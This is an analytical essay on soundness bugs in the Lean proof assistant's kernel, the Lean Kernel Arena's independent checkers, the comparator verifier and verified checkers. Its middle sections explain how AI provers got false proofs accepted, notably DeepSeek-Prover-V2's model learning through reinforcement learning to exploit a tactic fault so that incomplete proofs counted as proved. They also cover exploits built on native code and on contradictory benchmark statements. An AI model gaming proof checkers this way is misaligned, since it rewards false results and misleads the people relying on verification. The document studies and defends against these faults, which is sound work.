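Lean's developers also looked at the arithmetic library GMP, which the kernel uses for large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had used version 6.1.2. Lean now requires at least 6.3.0. By default, the kernel also does not compute numbers larger than 128 MB, which is enough for over 300 million decimal digits. This limit saves time and memory, and keeps the arithmetic to sizes for which GMP has had plenty of use.

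### How long the bugs had been there

Rocq's developers dated the origin of many of their bugs. Lean's developers did not do so for these, but the arena's tests give a minimum age for three of them. Official version 4.28.0 accepted the test based on the Collatz exploit, the test for the recursor bug, and the one in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, which combines the stored equalities with the faulty check for propositions. Lean has a new release about once a month, so version 4.28.0 came out roughly five months before 4.33.0. It was the oldest official version in these tests, so the bugs may be much older.

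Claude Opus 4.6 therefore probably missed at least three holes in March. With a 78% chance of finding each one, the upper limit from the Rocq results, it would have missed all three only about 1% of the time. Its chance of finding a hole in Lean must have been considerably lower.

VulnCheck lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug, but as with the Rocq advisories, this may only mean that nobody traced when the bug was introduced. The first release candidate for 4.33.0 was also affected.

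If none of the eight bugs was new in July, version 4.32.0 contained all of them. The earlier estimate for the core of Rocq's kernel was also eight, although Lean's eight include one in the module system and one in the runtime. Lean's kernel had looked safer than this because its list of past bugs was much shorter than Rocq's. Lean's developers fixed the eight bugs in a month. At 4.4 a year, the average rate on Rocq's list between 2018 and 2024, finding that many would have taken nearly two years.

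Some of that speed came from extra attention after the Collatz case, so better models don't explain all of it. The pace may also have slowed afterwards. The highlights of version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, list the same three soundness fixes as 4.33.1, plus further hardening. In late November the Lean Kernel Arena reported that official version 4.35.0 rejected all of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs. The known holes those proofs cover had therefore stayed closed, but a stronger search could still find others.

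### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

After the Collatz case, Lawrence Paulson asked why Lean's kernel had to contain so much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he said he was not gloating, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and, for all he knew, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". He objected to the design, arguing that only systems that keep proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

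The alternative is to build complicated features from simple ones. In Isabelle and HOL Light, a program outside the kernel constructs each inductive type or recursive function from more basic definitions and proves that the result behaves as expected. The kernel checks every step, so a mistake in that program makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem. Lean's kernel does this work itself, so that code is part of the trusted base.

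The bugs of 2026 give Paulson's argument considerable support. Five of the eight could not have occurred in a kernel like HOL Light's, which has no nested types to translate, no universe levels, no complicated equality test and no projections from proofs to guard. The other three involved free variables, the module system and an overflowing counter, and similar mistakes can occur in other kernels. A small kernel must still handle definitions correctly, as Isabelle's inconsistency of 2015 showed.

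Several commenters on Hacker News defended the larger kernel. One pointed out that Rocq and Lean can evaluate recursive functions inside the kernel, whereas HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation and leaves the rest to outside programs. Users of Rocq and Lean also want their proofs to contain programs they can run, so their kernels need rules for recursion. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone extracts programs from proof objects, and that Isabelle can export programs without keeping such objects. On this view, developers should start from a simple kernel and add fast evaluation only through extensions they have proved correct.

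A third commenter thought the distinction made little difference, because every proof assistant has to do this work somewhere, whether or not people call that part the kernel. The amount of code is about the same either way, but only mistakes inside the kernel can let someone prove False.

Another dispute concerned what Lean stores. Replying to an earlier post by Paulson, from April, nrds accused him of a serious misconception in thinking that Lean checks one massive proof object with all its definitions unfolded. According to nrds, Lean makes the same memory saving that Paulson admires in the LCF design. This may answer a complaint about wasted memory, but it doesn't explain why the rules for nested types have to be in the kernel.

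Paulson had been less concerned about deliberate attacks. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, he imagined a contractor who cuts corners in a verified operating system and hides it, but thought that designing a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia". The Collatz proof makes that position harder to defend, because its expression was contrived to get past two checkers at once. Paulson also wrote that an independent checker is itself a large piece of software that someone has to trust, and nanoda's bugs confirm this.

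Lean's developers kept inductive types in the kernel but added a check on the code that handles them. Previously, the kernel installed each recursor it generated without checking it again. Since version 4.33.1, it has type-checked the recursor and confirmed that each computation rule returns a result of the expected type. This would have caught the mismatched recursor even if the equality bug that caused it had remained. The new check relies on the kernel's type checker and equality test, so a bug in either could still defeat it.

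## AI provers that get false results accepted without a kernel bug

The Lean bugs of July and August 2026 were in the kernel or in code that it depends on. A prover that earns credit for every accepted proof seldom needs such a bug to get credit for a bad one. Lean's parser, elaborator and tactics process the prover's text before the kernel checks the proof, and a script then reads Lean's output and counts the successes. A fault in any of these can cause a bad proof to be counted. The statement being proved may also be wrong.

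If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a fault in these outer layers and one in 100 million exploits a kernel bug, the prover will reach the outer fault first 9,999 times out of 10,000. These rates are invented, but outer faults are plausibly easier to hit. The Collatz exploit needed a contrived type definition that two kernels wrongly accepted, whereas the best-documented exploit of an outer layer took about ten lines of ordinary-looking proof.

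### What DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to do

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that the company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. DeepSeek trained both with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

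The training method compares each proof with the other attempts at the same problem. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeeds, each accepted proof scores

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each passing proof scores 1, but if only one passes, it scores about 5.6. So when a trick gets a single false proof accepted on a problem too hard for the model, training reinforces it much more strongly than a valid proof of an easier problem.

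The small model used such a trick with a Lean tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma and fills the gap with a placeholder while the user is still working. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that in these proofs another error stopped Lean before it printed the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean reported no error, so the theorem counted as proved although the kernel had never checked it.

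At least three of the published proofs had this fault. One was for miniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition. Lean's developers removed the fault in version 4.20.0.

The scores already contained a clue. Ren and colleagues tested each model with and without written reasoning before the proof. These are the PutnamBench problems that each solved in 1,024 attempts:

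| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

Reasoning tripled the large model's score and halved the small one's. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model had solved 13 problems the large one had not, which raised the models' combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The small model often used two lemmas about cardinal numbers, and the main text of their paper presents this as a skill the model discovered through reinforcement learning.

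By 7 May 2025, members of the Lean community were discussing the pattern as a way to trick Lean. *LeanTree* (2025) identifies the two PutnamBench proofs as incorrect and suggests the trick may explain why the small model beat the large one on such problems. If those two are among the 13 and the large model's proofs are sound, the true total is between 49 and 60.

### How many proofs an audit removed

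Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later reran the small model on PutnamBench with a version of Lean that still had the fault. They compared plain sampling, in which the model writes many proofs, with a tree search that uses Lean's checks to decide which proof plans to pursue. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind each accepted proof and removed the proofs that relied on the placeholder.

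| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts produced one more genuine solution and four more false ones. The same increase gave tree search nine more genuine solutions and eight more false ones. Each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method for the false proofs. The audit supports their caution, since at 128 attempts it removed 44% of the accepted proofs from plain sampling and 43% from tree search.

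Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no proof that relied on the placeholder. The DeepSeek model attempted something like the trick on only one of 200 physics problems, and failed. It had evidently learned a habit that worked on certain problems rather than a general method of attacking Lean. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, found it interesting that the model had not learned to use a guaranteed winning move everywhere.

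This probably happens more often than published models show. In the discussion *A better Lean checker* (2025), Jason Rute pointed out that Lean has a setting that skips the kernel's check. A model that discovered this setting during training would soon use it for everything, and its developers would notice and not release the model. The public therefore sees only exploits that were too subtle or rare for developers to notice.

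### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the software auditing company Trail of Bits showed an apparent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, traces the proof to a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has both a logical definition of this function, which the kernel uses in proofs, and faster native code for it, which runs in compiled programs. For certain extreme inputs, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the native code returned the whole string.

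Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code, and Lean accepts the result on trust. Trail of Bits could use it to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

The kernel worked correctly. Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that the compiled program gave the right answer, and here that axiom was false. Anyone who asked Lean for the theorem's axioms would have seen it listed beside the three standard ones, but a reader who relied on the blue check marks in the editor would have thought the proof had passed.

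Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch itself within five days.

More faults of this kind are likely. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's 2025 discussion, estimated that Lean contains hundreds of places where native code stands in for a logical definition, and thought it very unlikely that all of them are correct. Lean does not track these substitutions as it tracks axioms. A searcher that reads code can compare the two versions of each function, which is much easier than looking for an inconsistency in the kernel. An operator can easily avoid these faults by refusing every proof that depends on the compiler.

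### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Checking axioms does not help when the statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited about 10,000 statements from five benchmarks of Lean problems (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench) and from modified copies of those benchmarks. Their programs produced 4,833 findings. The researchers class 398 of them as certified, meaning a machine-checked argument shows the defect.

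Neither figure is an error rate. The audit counted copies of the same benchmark separately, so one mistake can appear several times. Most findings are warnings about Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero equals 0. The researchers checked a sample of 55 such warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. Half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in a single benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench. A prover can cite an axiom instead of proving it, which spoils the test, but the axiom may well be true.

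Contradictory assumptions are the most useful defects for a dishonest prover. One CombiBench problem concerned an infinite word that repeats after $N$ letters, where $N$ is the shortest such period. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and it counts as a period in Lean because shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and a model proved the theorem by deriving False from them, without addressing the actual problem. The kernel correctly accepted this proof. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

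A statement can also be merely easier to prove than intended. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had asked. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Nothing in this case suggests an attack. A prover that tries many approaches will find the easy proof that a badly written statement allows.

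Other defects make a problem impossible to prove, which lowers scores. The researchers corrected 20 defective statements by hand and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek's small model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. An evaluator could also deliberately include false statements with known counterexamples in a benchmark, because any accepted proof of one would reveal a fault in the checking.

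### What comparator checks

Before 2025, careful Lean users mostly checked proofs by listing their axioms and running lean4checker, which passes the finished declarations through the kernel again. Neither check compares the result with the theorem the user wanted. In a simple example from Rute, a file locally redefines "+" as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0, and both checks pass. Lean4checker would also have missed DeepSeek's trick, because it does not check whether the expected theorem is present, and as Carneiro remarked, a compiled file could be well formed and empty.

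SafeVerify, a tool by a developer who goes by GasStationManager, compares a submission with a reference file. It rechecks the submission in the kernel and confirms that the theorems match and use only permitted axioms. Carneiro found that it trusted any other files the submission imported, so an attacker could hide bad declarations there. This did not matter on the website the tool was originally built for, which accepts only single files.

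Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, assumes a more dangerous opponent. Its developer Henrik Böving explained the design in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). The operator supplies a trusted file containing the statement without a proof, and comparator treats the submission as potentially malicious in every respect. It works as follows:

1. The operator lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow.
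2. Comparator compiles the trusted file. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what any program hidden in the submission can do to the computer.
3. A separate process, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled submission as data. An attacker who took over this process could send comparator false data but could not make it announce a success.
4. Comparator rejects the submission if it contains an axiom that is not on the list.
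5. It compares each theorem's statement with the trusted copy, together with every definition that the statement uses directly or indirectly. They must match symbol for symbol.
6. The kernel checks the exported proof, and the operator can give the same export to other checkers such as nanoda.

Böving's first version implemented steps 4 to 6 in only 176 lines of code. The isolation and the export take up most of the running time.

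| Fault | Does comparator stop it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's unfinished proofs | yes: the theorem is missing or rests on a placeholder |
| "+" redefined in the submission | yes: the statement no longer matches |
| The string function | yes, unless the operator allows axioms about compiled code |
| Contradictory assumptions in the trusted file | no |
| Trusted statement weaker than intended | no |

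Ammanamanchi and colleagues disagree about the first row, listing DeepSeek's fault among those comparator does not address. That is hard to reconcile with Böving's statement that comparator works from the compiled output, where a theorem that Lean silently dropped would not be there to match.

Comparator depends on the kernel for its last step, and the bug behind the Collatz disproof got past Comparator when the official kernel was the only checker. Böving also mentioned that a submission might alter a part of Lean's basic library that the trusted statement never uses, but he considered this unlikely and expected a second checker to deal with it.

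For anyone who uses comparator properly, the trusted file becomes the weakest point. Rute expected many such files to contain mistakes and many theorems to come without one. Böving called extracting the file from the AI's own submission, though convenient, an easy trap. Rute suggested that someone rewrite the statement without relying on the submission, then use the submitted proof to prove the new version. This works well for a theorem like Fermat's, which fits on one line, but is much harder when the statement relies on dozens of new definitions.

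AI models can help review statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 87% and 30%. Newer models may do better. For now, a person still has to read the statement, though that is far less work than reading the proof.

Comparator's slowness limits its use during training, when models learn these tricks. Böving measured about 20 seconds on one processor core for a recent proof of an Erdős problem, and guessed that training would need a second or less. But the checks can run in parallel. At 20 seconds each, checking the 8,192 proofs from one round of DeepSeek's training would take about 46 hours on one core and less than three minutes on a thousand. The actual computing time would be lower, because only proofs that Lean has already accepted need the full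 check. A developer could also run comparator on a random sample of rewarded proofs while training continues. If a trick accounts for 1% of them, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

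## The Lean Kernel Arena and the value of several independent checkers

De Moura argues for running several checkers on the same proof, as comparator allows, because an exploit must then get past all of them. The added difficulty depends on how often different checkers accept the same bad proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, has the best data on this.

### How the Arena tests a checker

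Joachim Breitner announced the Arena in January 2026. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a thread in the Lean community's chat, Breitner (2026) explains that each test is a proof exported as JSON, a common text format for data. Each part of an expression has its own numbered entry, which other entries refer to by number. The theorem that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1 takes 572 lines, including the definitions it uses. The export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, takes 5.9 GB. A checker reads the file and accepts the proof, rejects it, or declines because the checker lacks a feature it needs.

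The Arena had five checkers in late February, seven in March and 36 entries on 28 November. An early copy of Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"*, the page for a dummy program that rejects everything, lists 42 invalid proofs among the tests. By 28 November the tests included 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

Many of the tests record bugs that people found in checkers. Breitner wrote a simple checker called mini and promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, because every hole meant a missing test.

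Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes two proofs of False that nanoda accepted until Bailey fixed it. One exploited the way nanoda compared universe levels. In Lean, imax(u, v) is 0 when v is 0 and max(u, v) otherwise. Nanoda accepted that imax(u, v) + 1 is at most imax(u, v), which for u = v = 0 means that 1 is at most 0. A proof could use this to move a type down one level and then convert True into False.

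The other exploited the export file, which contains a recursor for each inductive type and the rules for computing with it. A checker should derive these rules and compare them with the ones in the file, but nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves. A file could therefore supply a false rule for the natural numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 found two proofs of False in nanoda in March. These may be the same two, but the Arena lists no finder for them. It credits another invalid proof to Anthony Wang, who used the AI prover Aristotle.

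A checker that trusts the export file can fail in simple ways. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "extra-rec"*, a 21-line file, adds a second recursor to the type False and declares that this recursor is a proof of False. An obvious fix is to look up the type each recursor is declared to belong to and check the recursor against it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "orphan-rec"* gets past this check with a recursor that is declared to belong to no type. Anyone who writes a new checker has to close holes like these as well as those in the logic.

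Jason Rute suggested extending the Arena to tools like comparator and SafeVerify. Breitner preferred to limit it to checkers, as a "walled garden" where the only question is whether a given file contains a good proof. The Arena's results therefore don't cover attacks on the parser, the sandbox or the statement of the theorem.

### Nine entries that accept an invalid proof

On 28 November, 27 of the 36 entries accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, though 12 of those 27 declined to judge at least one. The other nine each accepted between one and six.

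| Entry | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Checks all of Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 0 | yes |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 0 | yes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 11 | no |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | 59 | no |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 0 | no |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | yes |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 19 | no |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 3 | no |
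| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 | no |

Most of these checkers are unfinished, and six of the nine can't yet check Mathlib. A developer's description doesn't help much in choosing among them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls that checker "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject all 97. Their developers can download the tests and fix whatever fails, so a perfect score shows only that a checker doesn't repeat the known mistakes.

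Fourteen of the invalid proofs fool at least one entry, and seven fool two or more:

| Invalid proof | Entries that accept it |
|---|---|
| rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| nested-name-capture | nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| nested-rec-hijack | rpylean, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| nested-rec-rule-nfields | nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
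| rec-rule-proof-irrel | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean |
| const-level-arity | canonical-min, rpylean |
| inductive-undeclared-universe | vow-lean-kernel, nanoclo-fortran |

Four of these seven involve nested inductive types, the feature behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Only five of the 97 invalid proofs have "nested" in their names, but those five account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances. Developers working separately evidently found the same part of the kernel difficult.

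The results are better for the 25 entries that can check all of Mathlib. No two of them accept the same invalid proof, so using any two together would have stopped all 97. However, most of the tests target a single mistake, so they don't show whether an attacker could combine mistakes in two checkers.

### Fewer designs than entries

The 36 entries include fewer than 36 independent checkers. Three pairs have matching version tags and are presumably two builds of one program: kefir and kefir-wasm, pestka and pestka-wasm, and the two metaleans. Official-nightly is a development version of the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean comes directly from the official C++ code, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda that represents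 variables differently.

This leaves at most 30 designs, and fewer if names are a guide. Four entries have names that begin with "con-", three are called tenet, two are called nanoclo, and sokonanoda probably derives from nanoda. Counting each of these families once gives 23. Some of the 23 may still be related despite their different names. Kiota is among the clearer cases of a separate design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* states that the developer wrote kiota from scratch, and that kiota itself derives some of the data that other checkers might take from the export file on trust.

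Checkers written in different programming languages can still share a design. The tenet family has versions in C#, Haskell and Java, and other entries use COBOL, assembly and the typesetting language TeX. A new language protects against faults in a compiler or runtime, such as the counter that overflowed in Lean's, but a developer who translates a checker line by line also copies any wrong rules.

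The 30 corner cases offer a rough way to compare designs, because a checker can answer either way without being wrong. This table counts how often two checkers gave opposite answers in the 28 cases that both decided:

| Pair | Known relationship | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda and nanobruijn | fork | 0 |
| official and ind-models | Breitner's checker | 0 |
| official and lean4lean | port | 3 |
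| official and nanoda | written separately | 5 |
| official and nano-lean | not stated | 11 |

The four "con-" entries also agree on every corner case, including one that only they accept, which supports the guess that they are related.

Two checkers can give identical answers even if neither copied the other's code, because developers often imitate the official kernel's behavior on purpose. Lean has no complete specification for checkers, and Breitner wrote that there was little besides the official kernel to go by. In January, for example, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could use this to prove False, but half an hour after James Hanson mentioned it, Bailey reported that nanoda now made the same check as the official kernel. Such changes make results easier to compare, but developers who match the official kernel may also copy a mistake in it because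 they take it for a rule.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs.

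The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as often as independent failures would predict. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that some programs failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had made apparently different mistakes.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two teams that work separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

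$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each program fails on half of these, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

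The Arena shows the same pattern. If we count each of the 23 families once, there are 12 cases in which two families accept the same invalid proof. If the same number of mistakes were spread at random, there would be two or three. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people added many of the tests after a particular checker had failed on something similar.

Choosing checkers with different weak points could reduce the variance term. For example, a checker that builds inductive types from simpler definitions probably has different weak points from one that handles them directly. Such a difference in design is a better reason to add a checker than the programming language it is written in.

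### When one proof has to pass every checker

These results concern inputs that arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the input, so it hardly matters how rare failures are among ordinary proofs. An attack succeeds if some proof of False passes all the checkers and the attacker can find it.

For an invalid proof to pass all the checkers, each checker must either wrongly accept each invalid part or never check it. The checkers need not have the same bug.

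Lean's 2022 arithmetic bug was of the first kind. The official kernel had a mistake in its fast arithmetic on large numbers, and someone used the mistake to prove False. Nanoda rejected the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a kernel keeps only the last 32 bits of a remainder. Dividing $2^{65}$ by $2^{33}+1$ leaves $2^{32}+1$, but this kernel would get 1. A second checker with its own arithmetic would get the right remainder and reject any step that relied on the wrong one.

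A second arithmetic bug, in nanoda, would not necessarily help the attacker. Suppose nanoda gets certain products wrong. A proof that uses the false remainder fails in nanoda, a proof that uses the false product fails in the official kernel, and a proof that uses both fails in both checkers. The attacker also can't hide a false step in a program branch that never runs, because a kernel normally type-checks every branch.

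Parts that a checker never inspects are more dangerous. If the official kernel skips some part, the attacker can fill it with any suitable expression that nanoda wrongly accepts, even if the two bugs are unrelated. The Collatz proof got past the official kernel and an older version of nanoda in this way.

| First checker | Second checker | Can one proof pass both? |
|---|---|---|
| misjudges one term | misjudges a different term | usually not |
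| misjudges one term | misjudges the same term | yes |
| skips a part | misjudges a term that fits there | often |
| skips a part | skips a different part | usually not |
| skips a part | skips the same part | yes |

A third, independently written checker makes the attack considerably harder. The attack then succeeds only if that checker also skips the same part or wrongly accepts the same expression as the second checker. A port of an existing checker adds much less, as with lean4lean in the Collatz case.

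### Did an exploit have to defeat every kernel?

The eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July and August are a small test of de Moura's claim. Nanoda's behaviour is on record for four of them. One of the four could still have been exploited with the latest nanoda as a second checker, and two could have been with the week-old version that accepted the Collatz proof. The second checker therefore helped, but it didn't make the official kernel's bugs harmless. Both checkers wrongly treated some propositions as ordinary types, so an attacker needed only one exploit to get past both.

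De Moura's claim about what an attacker has to achieve is correct if the user runs all the checkers, but many users don't. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a paper on verified programs for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a careful check that passes every declaration in the library through Lean's kernel a second time, which can't reveal a bug in that kernel. An attacker who knows that a user relies on this check only has to defeat one kernel, however many others exist.

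A single flaw in something the checkers have in common could also defeat all of them. All the Arena's entries share Lean's logic and an export format. If the exporter wrote out a different theorem from the one in the source file, every checker could correctly accept the wrong theorem.

### How much each further checker adds

A simple model gives an upper limit on the attacker's chances. Suppose each of $n$ checkers has a hole of its own that the attacker can find with probability $h$, independently of the others. With probability $s$ there is also a flaw common to all of them that the attacker can use. A proof of False can pass every checker only if there is a common flaw or every checker has a hole, so

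$$P(\text{false proof accepted}) \le s + (1-s)\,h^n.$$

This is only an upper bound because the separate holes may be impossible to combine in one proof.

With $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, three checkers reduce the limit to 17% and ten reduce it to 5%. But $h$ depends on the attacker, and nobody knows how good future AI provers will be at finding holes, so the table includes a much stronger attacker with $h = 0.9$. The middle column is for someone who doesn't know which attacker to expect and gives equal chances to $h = 0.1$ and $h = 0.9$.

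| Checkers | $h = 0.5$ | $h$ is 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 91% |
| 2 | 29% | 44% | 82% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | 74% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 22% | 38% |

The first two columns start at the same value because the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5. They then separate for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. An attacker strong enough to find a hole in one checker can probably find holes in the others, so the failures are not independent. Extra checkers reduce the risk from a weak attacker almost to the risk from the common flaw, but reduce the risk from a very strong attacker slowly.

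Against the strong attacker, most of the protection has to come from the difficulty of combining holes. If three checkers each have a hole, but only one set of holes in ten can be combined in a single proof, the limit for $h = 0.9$ falls from 74% to about 12%. Nobody has measured the fraction of sets that can be combined. To estimate it, researchers could plant known bugs in copies of several checkers and ask an AI prover for one proof that passes them all. The planted bugs should include both missing checks and wrong judgements, because the two combine very differently.

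Adding checkers cannot reduce the limit below $s$. Once several good checkers exist, a second exporter or a proof that Lean's logic is sound would help more than another checker for the same files. A formal proof that a checker is correct would lower $h$ instead.

### Cost and disagreement

Running more checkers takes little processor time. The Arena estimates processing time from the number of instructions each program executes. By this estimate, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and nano-lean, the fastest entry, takes 63 seconds. Twenty-two entries check all of Mathlib and accept none of the invalid proofs. Running all 22 on Mathlib would take about seven hours of processor time, and checking a single new theorem would usually take far less. Bailey attributes nanoda's speed mainly to its narrow purpose, which lets it use simpler data structures.

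Some mathematicians already use two checkers. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) presents theorems in number theory whose proofs depend on 123,010 definitions and theorems. The official kernel and nanoda both accepted the proofs through comparator. Comparator's protection against malicious proofs assumes a clean build, but here it reused files compiled earlier, outside the sandbox. This hardly matters for mathematicians checking their own work, but with an untrusted prover, the second checker would not make up for the missing isolation.

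A user who requires every checker to agree also inherits all their completeness bugs. Lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, and several other entries decline some. If the user throws away every proof that any checker rejects, adding a checker can do more harm than good. Investigating each disagreement instead mostly takes time, and it may reveal a soundness bug in one of the checkers that accepted the proof.

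## Checkers whose correctness has itself been proved

Ten ordinary checkers may offer little protection against an attacker who can find a hole in almost any of them. A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, so the same attacker should find nothing to exploit in its code. Four projects have worked towards verified checkers: Candle for HOL Light's logic, MetaRocq for Rocq, Lean4Lean for Lean, and Metamath Zero for a small logic of its own. Only Candle appears to have a finished correctness proof that covers the program its users run.

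### Correct code and consistent rules

Suppose a checker $K$ implements a set of rules $R$, and $R \vdash \varphi$ means that the rules can derive the statement $\varphi$. Two claims together guarantee that $K$ never accepts a proof of False:

$$\text{Correct code:}\quad K \text{ accepts a proof of } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; R \vdash \varphi$$

$$\text{Consistent rules:}\quad R \nvdash \text{False}$$

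The overflow bug that Carneiro found in Lean was a coding error that made the kernel accept an equation that does not follow from Lean's rules. BCF's code implemented its rules exactly, but the rules were inconsistent because one rewriting rule was false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that some checker for Lean never accepts False, and also that this checker accepts every derivable theorem when given a suitable proof. Lean could then prove that no derivation of False exists. That would be a proof of its own consistency, so Lean would have to be inconsistent.

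A consistency proof must therefore assume something that the system itself cannot prove. Harrison's 2006 verification of HOL Light deals with this using two proofs. The first, in ordinary HOL Light, shows that the system without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The second shows that the full system is consistent, using an added axiom that a much larger set exists.

For Lean, the extra assumption concerns inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them form a model of set theory. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces Carneiro's 2019 result that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent with any finite number of these cardinals added. Nobody can weaken this assumption, because Lean can build a model of set theory with any given finite number of these cardinals.

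Proving the code correct requires no such assumption. Correctness concerns how the program manipulates symbols, and a fairly weak theory of arithmetic can often prove it. To exploit a coding error, an attacker needs an input that makes the checker accept a statement the rules do not derive. A correctness proof rules out every such input, however contrived, so the attacker would have to find a contradiction in the rules instead. A contradiction in HOL Light's logic would also give a contradiction in standard set theory.

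### Candle

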